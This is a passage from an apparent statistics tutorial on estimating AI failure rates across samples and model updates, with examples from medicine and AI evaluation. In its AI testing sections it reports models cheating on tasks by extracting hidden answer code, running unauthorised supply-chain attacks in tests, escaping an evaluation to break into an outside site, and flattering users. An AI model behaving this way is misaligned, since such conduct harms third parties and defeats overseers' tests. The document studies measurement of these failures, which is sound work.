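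So far we have valued each sample by its number of trials, which undervalues a small sample that covers inputs missing from the large one. Suppose 10% of real requests are in Spanish, all 2,000 old trials were in English and the colleague's 20 were in Spanish. The right estimate weights each language's failure rate by its share of real requests, which gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. The small sample now has 10% of the weight instead of 1%. Without it, we would have no data on Spanish requests, and the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 10.9%.

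A small sample also deserves more attention if people checked its outcomes more carefully. If the people checking the large sample missed half the failures, a true failure rate of 2% would look like 1%. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a stricter review of AI agents on retail tasks raised GPT-5's failure rate from 21% to 42%. Part of that increase came from a stricter definition of failure, since the review also rejected runs in which the agent reached the right result by breaking the rules. Two samples need the same definition of failure before anyone combines them.

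Twenty careful trials are too few to measure how many failures the old checks missed, but they may give a tester reason to recheck some of the old trials. The recheck has to include successes as well as failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is a serious defect, but an audit of problems that models often fail is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, so using it alone to correct the scores would tend to raise them.

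Correlation within the large sample has a similar effect. In the earlier example of 20 prompts run 100 times each, leaving out the 20 trials on new prompts shifts the estimate by 0.9 points and raises the standard error by 14%.

The last exception is a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. One new failure in 2,020 trials barely changes the overall rate, but the tester learns what to look for, and the new failure may be far more harmful than those already recorded. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the larger body of evidence and launched the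 update, but began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout and called the launch "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so running more of them would not have helped. The experts had not identified the problem either, but their unease was a reason to investigate before launch.

### Why the choice must not depend on the result

If all the samples come from one urn, a sample's size has nothing to do with its failure rate, so a tester can leave out every sample with fewer than 50 trials and still get an estimate that is right on average. Leaving out samples because they contain many failures would make the estimate too low on average.

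Suppose a system fails 5% of the time and a team tests it in batches of 20. About 35.8% of batches have no failures, 37.7% have exactly one, and 26.4% have two or more. If the team drops the batches with two or more as flukes, the remaining batches average 0.51 failures (0.377/0.736). That is an apparent failure rate of 2.6%, about half the true rate. The dropped batches average a failure rate of 11.8%.

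More testing would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. After 1,000 batches, it would have about 14,700 trials left and would report a 95% interval from 2.3% to 2.8%. If the team reruns each bad batch until it has at most one failure, and counts only the final run, the apparent rate is also 2.6%. If it reruns each bad batch once and accepts the second result, the apparent rate is 3.2%.

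Deciding whether to include a small sample after seeing its results causes little bias when the other sample is much larger. If p is 1% and a tester adds the colleague's 20 trials to the 2,000 only when all 20 succeed, the estimate is too low by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. The bias becomes serious when people make this choice repeatedly or when small samples make up most of the record.

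### Selective omission in medicine

Trials of antidepressants are a well-documented case. Drug companies must report all their trials of a drug to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval for it, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such comparisons, gives the counts for 74 trials of older antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Journals published 37 of those 38 but only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles presented the outcome as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. Omission alone would have raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it further to 94%.

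These choices made the drugs look about a third more effective. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For four newer drugs the figures were 0.29 and 0.24, and the difference disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

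Omitted side effects are closer to our problem, because they are failures missing from a count. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 11 comparisons of published and unpublished accounts of the same medical studies. The published versions left out between 43% and 100% of the adverse events, with a median of 64%. If 64% of failures were missing from a count that still included all the trials, a true failure rate of 5% would look like 1.8%. Golder and colleagues acknowledge that the real share of missing events may be smaller, because researchers who find a large discrepancy are more likely to publish it.

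Leaving out data can barely change a rate and still affect a conclusion drawn from it. A trial published in 2000 compared two painkillers, rofecoxib (Vioxx) and naproxen. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by the editors of the journal that published the trial, reported that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking rofecoxib. With the extra period of observation included, the rofecoxib group had 20 heart attacks in 2,698 person-years instead of 17 in 2,315, so its rate rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 per 100 person-years. But the naproxen group had no more heart attacks in that period, and the relative risk rose from 4.25 to 5.00. The editors also said the omission had led to a misleading conclusion about which patients were at risk.

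Merck, the manufacturer, replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Fixing the date in advance normally guards against choosing data by their results. However, the trial counted stomach and bowel problems, which rofecoxib was supposed to reduce, for a month longer than it counted heart attacks.

Small published samples may already have been selected in this way. *Statistical power in clinical trials*, a study of psychiatric treatments, found that adequately large studies reported effects about 20% smaller than the others did. Some statisticians therefore recommend leaving out all small published studies. Excluding studies by size avoids the bias of choosing them by result, but it also discards sound small studies.

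### Selective omission in AI testing

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Publishing only the higher score would have gained 17 points over the lower one, or 8.5 over their average. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but this experiment doesn't depend on their view of the other companies.

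Selection can happen without any intention to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. For most of them, the reported score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

Automated logs can have the same fault. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared two ways of recording an AI agent's machine-learning experiments. A log that kept only successful trials omitted 43 of the 50 trials. Nobody could calculate the failure rate from such a log, because it lacks both the failures and the total number of trials.

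Discarding doubtful runs is also risky if they are concentrated in certain tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regards neither estimate as robust.

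Some exclusions are reasonable because the reason lies outside the system under test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Even if those tasks were unusually hard or easy, leaving them out could change the failure rate by at most 3.2 percentage points. That is small for a model that fails on 20% of tasks, but not for one that fails on 1%.

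In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the testers repeated a run if the test setup, not the agent, had decided the outcome. The simulated user sometimes gave the agent wrong answers, and the testers excluded a run for this reason only if the wrong answer could have changed a criterion that the agent had failed. This exclusion rule depends on the result, since it can remove failures but not lucky successes, so the testers recalculated the scores with all the excluded runs put back. No agent's completion or trust rate moved by more than 0.8 points.

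## What changes in a failure rate when a system is updated?

So far the large and small samples have come from the same urn. After an update, they may come from different urns. Only some changes leave most of the old record usable, so we need to know what the update changed before deciding how much weight to give that record.

### Where a change can come from

Suppose the inputs fall into several kinds. A share s₁ of them is of the first kind, on which the system fails with probability p₁, and so on for the other kinds. The true failure rate is then

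p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

The people counting failures may also make mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, and they catch a share c of the failures and wrongly count a share f of the successes as failures, the observed rate in a large sample will be close to cp + f(1 − p).

A change to the system itself alters p₁, p₂ and the rest. This is like repainting some of the balls in the urn, usually some from white to black and some from black to white. A change in the inputs alters the shares, as happened when the payroll program moved to Dublin. The urn then holds a different mix of balls, but each kind keeps its old colours.

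A change in how failures are recorded alters c and f, so the observed failure rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. If reviewers who used to catch half the failures get a tool that catches 90% of them, the observed rate for a system with a true failure rate of 2% rises from 1% to 1.8%. Faults in the test set-up can also mislead. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published scores for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

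The outcome of an input also depends on what surrounds the AI model: settings such as the temperature, the developer's standing instructions placed before the user's text, the tools the model can call, and the filters that block some requests or answers. Changing any of these can change the outcome for the same input, so we count the result as a new version even when the model itself is unchanged.

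Reliability engineers have a similar list for machines. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, write overall reliability as the reliability of the design, minus losses from production, use and maintenance, plus gains from later changes. They call the formula simplistic. Counting later changes as gains suits a machine that its makers modify as they learn from experience, but a software update can also reduce reliability.

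### A better version with a higher failure rate

Suppose a system receives easy and hard requests. The old version fails on 0.5% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and 90% of its requests are easy. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%. The new version fails on 0.4% of easy requests and 8% of hard ones, a fifth less often on each. But half of its requests are hard, perhaps because users have heard that it handles them better. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 8%, or 4.2%. Comparing only the overall rates would wrongly suggest that the update made the system nearly three times as likely to fail on the same requests.

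Reweighting removes the effect of the mix. We keep each version's failure rate on each kind of request and apply the same shares to both:

| | Easy | Hard | Overall, 90% easy | Overall, 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.5% | 10% | 1.45% | 5.25% |
| New version | 0.4% | 8% | 1.16% | 4.2% |

With the old mix, the new version would fail 1.16% of the time. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the total.

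We judge the update by comparing two figures in the same column. To forecast next month's failures, we use 4.2%, the rate for the mix of requests users now send. If the requests had changed but the system had not, we could still use the old trials for the forecast, and the best estimate would be 5.25%.

How much of the rise from 1.45% to 4.2% is due to the mix depends on whether we change the version or the mix first. If we change the version first, the update lowers the rate by 0.29 points and the mix raises it by 3.04. If we change the mix first, the mix raises the rate by 3.80 points and the update lowers it by 1.05.

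Reweighting also reduces precision. Suppose the old record has 1,800 easy trials and 200 hard ones. With the old mix, the estimate of 1.45% has a standard error of about 0.26 points. With the new mix, half the weight falls on the 200 hard trials, and the standard error rises to 1.06 points. The 2,000 trials are then about as informative as 440 trials drawn from the new mix. A small sample of the new version is even less precise. With ten easy and ten hard trials, the reweighted rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, far more than the 0.29-point difference between the two versions.

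The method works only if each trial is labelled easy or hard and both samples include trials of each kind. It also assumes that this year's hard requests resemble last year's. If users have started sending harder ones, the new version will look worse than it is, and an easy-or-hard label can't correct for that.

### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of updates to AI models, had several of these problems. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives some of its results as failure rates. The models should have refused the sensitive questions, so a direct answer counts as a failure. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round such refusals.

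| Test | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | 16.0% | 48.9% | 50.4% | 23.8% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle | 500 | 16.4% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions with a jailbreak | 100 | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code, as the model wrote it | 50 | 48% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
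| Code, without surrounding text | 50 | 48% | 30% | 54% | 52% |

Many of these rates moved by tens of percentage points in three months. GPT-4 got worse at the two number puzzles while GPT-3.5 got better, and GPT-4 also became harder to misuse. Because the changes differed by model and task, no single number describes how much the updates changed the failure rate.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often answers changed between two runs of the same version. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March GPT-3.5, and 7.0% differed between two runs of the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, so randomness between runs accounts for only a small part of the difference.

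A system's total failure rate can change little even when an update changes many of its answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's failure rate rose 4.2 points, from 13.4% to 17.6%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the update broke 8.2% of the answers and fixed 4.0%.

The result on prime numbers attracted the most attention, and the drop first reported was even larger than the one in the table. The first edition of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 identified 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

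Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and saw the reverse. The March version almost always answered "prime", the June version almost always answered "composite", and neither really did the division needed to check. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour (what it does with a given prompt) had changed, but that the original study offered no evidence that its capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) had declined.

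The edition in the table has 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on it falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If GPT-4's answers on the primes were the same in both editions, the March version got about 70.4% of the composites right and the June version about 99.8%. The 70.4% doesn't fit a March version that almost always answers "prime", but the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5, and they note that the March version recognised such numbers. A model that recognised only those and called every other number prime would have got about 67% of the composites right, which is close to 70.4%.

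Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. If we reweight the results to match that share, the March version would fail on about 27% of numbers picked at random from that range, and the June version on about 11%. The update therefore tripled the failure rate on the balanced set, multiplied it by 40 on primes alone, and cut it by more than half on random numbers. The June version fails less often than the March version whenever fewer than about 24% of the numbers are prime.

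The two code rows differ in what counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 problems straight to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the judge rejected, and the failure rate rose from 48% to 90%. When the researchers removed the extra text, the rate instead fell from 48% to 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the original count penalised the model for trying to be helpful. They are right for someone who reads the code on a screen, because the count treated usable code as a failure. But a company that fed the output directly into other software would have seen its product break, and for that company 90% was the true rate. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, and warn that drift in behaviour makes it hard to build reliable products on such models.

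### Changes under one name

The March and June versions of GPT-4 had separate, dated names, so a tester could choose between them. Providers also offer undated names, which they can point at a newer version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one undated name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A tester who recorded only the name would have pooled the two sets of conversations as one sample.

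Failure rates can also change when the provider doesn't intend to change anything. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the poor answers to three infrastructure faults. From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began inserting stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The same day, new code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable word.

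The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic does not give failure rates, but made-up ones show why such a fault is hard to see. Suppose the model fails on 1% of requests normally and on 10% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate is 1.07%. A test of 2,000 prompts would produce about 21 failures instead of 20, and chance alone typically moves the count by four or five. In the worst hour the overall rate would have been 2.4%, but only a test run during that hour would have detected the increase to that level.

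The bad answers were also spread unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a few people had a long run of bad answers and others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 on Bedrock would have learned almost nothing about its failure rate on Anthropic's own service.

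Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company had used small "canary" releases and benchmarks, and has since promised to test continuously on the systems that serve its users. Continuous testing would catch changes that pre-release tests can't, since these faults arose after the models were in service.

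### One model with different software around it

An AI model that acts in a computer environment needs a harness, the software that passes it the state of the task and carries out its replies. The ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

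ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in a standard harness and in an adapter, each with six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. By our definition, these twelve combinations are twelve versions. In the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The lowest came from the "low" setting, although the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all. In the adapter, the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. These scores are not success rates, since they also depend on how few actions the model needs.

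Bedford and colleagues call this kind of range "tolerance uncertainty". They write a failure rate as λ(e), where e stands for the conditions of design and use, and the range runs from the lowest λ(e) to the highest. They also warn that it doesn't always make sense to put a probability distribution on e, because somebody chooses it. A developer chooses a harness rather than getting one at random, so an average over ARC Prize's twelve results would not describe anyone's use of the model. More runs would not narrow the gap between the harnesses.

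A change of harness can be mistaken for a change of model. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and concedes that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the change of model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter added the other 37 points. A change of harness alone tripled Sol's score when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history, as reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

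### Successive versions on the same test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run several of its tests on successive OpenAI models, so readers can follow one kind of failure over three versions. All three tests in the table concern computer security.

| Version | Cheated on security tasks | Attacked software outside the test's scope | Did not take over the simulated network |
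|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 0% |

The cheating rates come from tasks in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. The Decoder reports that AISI counted workarounds and forbidden actions as cheating, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. That rate has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, and the three rates lie within 2.7 points of one another. The two updates seem to have changed the cheating rate very little.

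The middle column comes from a test that AISI published in September 2026. It gave the models hard security problems in a simulated environment and recorded whether they carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If Sol and Astra had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 3 attacks by Sol and 14 by Astra. Even with only 48 runs each, the gap would be about three standard errors if the runs were independent.

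AISI measured these rates in a particular configuration. It tested Astra before release, with the filters that should block such activity switched off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, suggests that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may explain some of the attacks. Although the 29.2% is good evidence that Astra differs from Sol under these conditions, it doesn't reliably show how often the released model would carry out such attacks when customers use it.

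The last column shows a test of ability, in which the model fails if it cannot break in. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The failure rate fell from 100% to zero in one update and stayed at zero after the next.

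Twelve runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about 22% at 95% confidence, but only on this one network. The task was also easier than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI plans to correct this in the next edition of the test, so its results will not be comparable with these.

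The change in failure rate from one version to the next differed widely across the three columns. It was within the range of chance for cheating, 23 percentage points for supply-chain attacks and 100 percentage points for the simulated network. An estimate of the typical change therefore has to come from tests that resemble the failure in question.

Tests of apparently similar behaviour can even show changes in opposite directions. OpenAI's launch page for Astra describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. In AISI's test, a related problem became more than four times as common after the update.

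### Retesting on repaired cases

OpenAI built its test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A test modelled on a known failure checks whether that failure is likely to recur. Its results are a poor estimate of the overall failure rate, because developers work hardest on the failures they know about. The estimate is worst when developers test the new version on the same cases they used to fix it.

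Suppose a conventional program has 100 faults, each causing failures on a different 1 in 2,000 inputs, so the true failure rate p is 5%. Testers run 1,000 random inputs and see about 50 failures, caused by about 39 of the faults. The developers repair all 39 perfectly, and when the testers run the same 1,000 inputs again, none fails. The true failure rate is now 3.0%, because 61 faults remain. The zero-failure rule would put it below 0.3%, but the rule doesn't apply, because these 1,000 inputs would now succeed however many faults were left. A fresh sample of 1,000 would produce about 30 failures.

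The original test can be used to estimate the remaining rate. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials, estimates the probability that the next trial brings a kind not yet seen. In the example, about 30 of the 39 faults appeared only once in 1,000 trials, so the estimated remaining rate is 3.0%. This works if the repairs are perfect and introduce no new faults, and if someone can tell which failures share a cause. Identifying shared causes is usually easier for ordinary code than for a language model.

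Repairs to a language model may also be narrower. If developers train a model on the prompts it failed, it may learn to handle those prompts and little else. In the worst case, the model passes every prompt in the rerun and p is still about 5%. This is a form of contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor list contamination among the hard problems of testing language models. To avoid it, Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode.

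Retesting only the failed cases is misleading even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, and a tester runs each prompt once. About 100 fail. If the tester reruns those 100 on the same model, only about 10 fail again, so 90% of the failures appear to be fixed. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the chance of a repeat failure is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%, and 63% of the failures still appear to be fixed.

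Software engineers often keep inputs that caused failures and rerun them after each update, a practice known as regression testing. This is useful because a repeated failure shows that a repair has not held. However, successes on these inputs should not be counted when estimating p. That estimate requires new inputs that the developers did not use in the repair, drawn from the same distribution as real inputs.

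In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during one of AISI's evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how AISI examined the record of the attack and then built 100 varied scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. New scenarios can show whether a model's good conduct extends beyond the original case, but they still test for a kind of failure that people have already seen. AISI calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open technical question.

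## Can a small new sample show that the rate has changed?

We need trials of the new version to find out whether an update changed the failure rate, and often there are few of them. Adding 20 new trials to 2,000 old ones hardly affects the pooled rate, but comparing the two samples can still reveal a large change in the failure rate.

### Too many failures for the old rate

Suppose we know that the old version fails 1% of the time. If the new version has the same rate, 20 trials will contain at least one failure 18% of the time, but at least three only 0.1% of the time. One failure would therefore not be surprising, but three would be hard to explain as bad luck. Yet adding three failures in 20 new trials to 20 failures in 2,000 old trials raises the pooled rate only from 1% to 1.14%.

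The 0.1% is a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. It is correct only if the 20 trials are independent. Suppose instead that they come from running four prompts five times each, and that, as in an earlier example, about 1 prompt in 31 fails 31% of the time and the others never fail. Three or more failures then occur 2.4% of the time even if nothing has changed, usually because one prompt fails repeatedly.

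People often read a p-value as the probability that the rate is unchanged, but calculating that probability requires a prior. Let c be the probability, before the new trials, that the update changed the rate. Let A be the probability of the observed count if the rate changed, and B its probability if the rate stayed the same. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a change after the trials:

cA / (cA + (1 − c)B).

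This example assumes that c is 10% and that a changed rate is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the rate has changed, every count from 0 to 20 failures is equally likely, so A is 1/21, or 4.8%. For one failure, B is 16.5%, and the probability of a change falls from 10% to 3%. For three failures, it rises from 10% to 85%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for changed rates between 0 and 10%.

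| Failures in 20 trials | Probability if p is still 1% | Probability of a change, new rate anywhere from 0 to 100% | Probability of a change, new rate between 0 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 3% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 25% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 85% | 89% |

Whether a single failure counts for or against a change depends on the range assumed for the new rate. A rate picked evenly between 0 and 100% would usually produce far more than one failure in 20 trials, so one failure fits the old rate better. A rate picked evenly between 0 and 10% would often produce exactly one, so the same result can count for a change.

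The prior probability of a change matters too, even after three failures. With the wide range, someone who started at 1% would put the probability of a change at 33%, and someone who started at 50% would put it at 98%. A fourth failure would raise the first person's estimate to 92%. Analysts should write down both the range and the prior probability before anyone counts the failures, since it is easy to choose a range afterwards that supports the preferred answer.

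Twenty trials can't show an improvement on a failure rate of 1%, because they would most likely produce no failures even if the rate hadn't changed. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the rate is now below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures.

### When the old rate is also an estimate

We rarely know the old rate exactly. Fisher's exact test avoids the need to. Put the outcomes of both samples in one urn, and suppose that chance alone decided which of them belong to the small sample. If there are F failures among the N + n trials, the probability that exactly k of them fall in the small sample is

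C(F, k) × C(N + n − F, n − k) / C(N + n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unknown failure rate has dropped out of the formula, which is why Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, chose this test for detecting changes.

With 20 failures in 2,000 old trials and three in 20 new ones, the probability of three or more failures in the new sample is 0.13%, compared with 0.10% when we knew the old rate. The probability of one or more is 19% instead of 18%. The uncertainty in the old rate hardly matters because the new rate is so much more uncertain.

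Fisher's test also assumes that the samples are independent, but AI evaluators often give both versions the same prompts. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of three generations of open-source chat models, gave every generation the same 200 items. It compares the change between two generations with the change that chance would produce if both had their pooled rate. Because the items were the same, this baseline can overstate or understate the real effect of chance, so the audit reports the ratio of the observed change to the baseline, without a p-value.

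Running both versions on the same prompts can make a small sample much more informative. We count only the prompts whose outcome changed. If both versions have the same underlying rate, a change is as likely to go one way as the other. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same 24 research papers, with instructions to accept about 30%. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. If the rate were the same, the probability of all 19 changes going in the same direction would be about 4 in a million.

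The gap remained after several changes to the instructions and the surrounding software. In the setting where it was smallest, 43 points, ten papers went down and none went up. If papers were equally likely to move in either direction, a split that one-sided would have a probability of only 0.2%. Two dozen papers were enough to show the change because it was so large.

### How many trials a small change takes

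The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose we know the old rate p₀, accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want 80% power to detect a new rate p₁. The usual formula for the number of new trials is

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 980 trials, and detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 3,500. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, and an exact test needs somewhat more trials.

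With 20 trials, we could call two or more failures a change, which gives a false alarm 1.7% of the time. This rule would detect a doubling from 1% to 2% only 6% of the time. The new rate would have to be at least 14% for the rule to detect the change 80% of the time.

The figure of 980 also assumes that the old rate is known exactly. If that rate was estimated from 2,000 trials, detecting the doubling takes about 2,900 new trials, because the old rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points that new testing can't reduce. A tester who finds no significant difference in a small sample has therefore learned little about whether the rate doubled.

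### Two checkpoints of one model

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how this works in practice. One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a snapshot of the model from a later stage of development, and this one finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

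The success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally good, ten runs of each would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power would take about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, also provides evidence of an improvement. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone and 0.07 for a test that combines both simulations. These counts are weak support for AISI's conclusion that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases", though it may well be right.

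A p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean that the checkpoints are probably the same either. If we treat all success rates as equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. This calculation assumes that the two rates differ at least slightly, and considers only which is higher. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each run completed (the earlier checkpoint averaged 22), and comparing these step counts would use more of the information in ten runs than counting complete successes.

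### Testing again and again

Providers do not always announce updates, so a tester may have to keep watching for them. Repeating an ordinary test is a poor way to do this. Suppose a team runs 20 trials every week on a system whose failure rate stays at 1%. If the team treats two or more failures in a week as a sign of change, it has a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to three failures reduces that chance to 5%, but the team will then miss many real changes.

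The problem is worse when people repeat the test after every result. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of testing the most recent results at the 5% level each time a new one arrives. This gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In the streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

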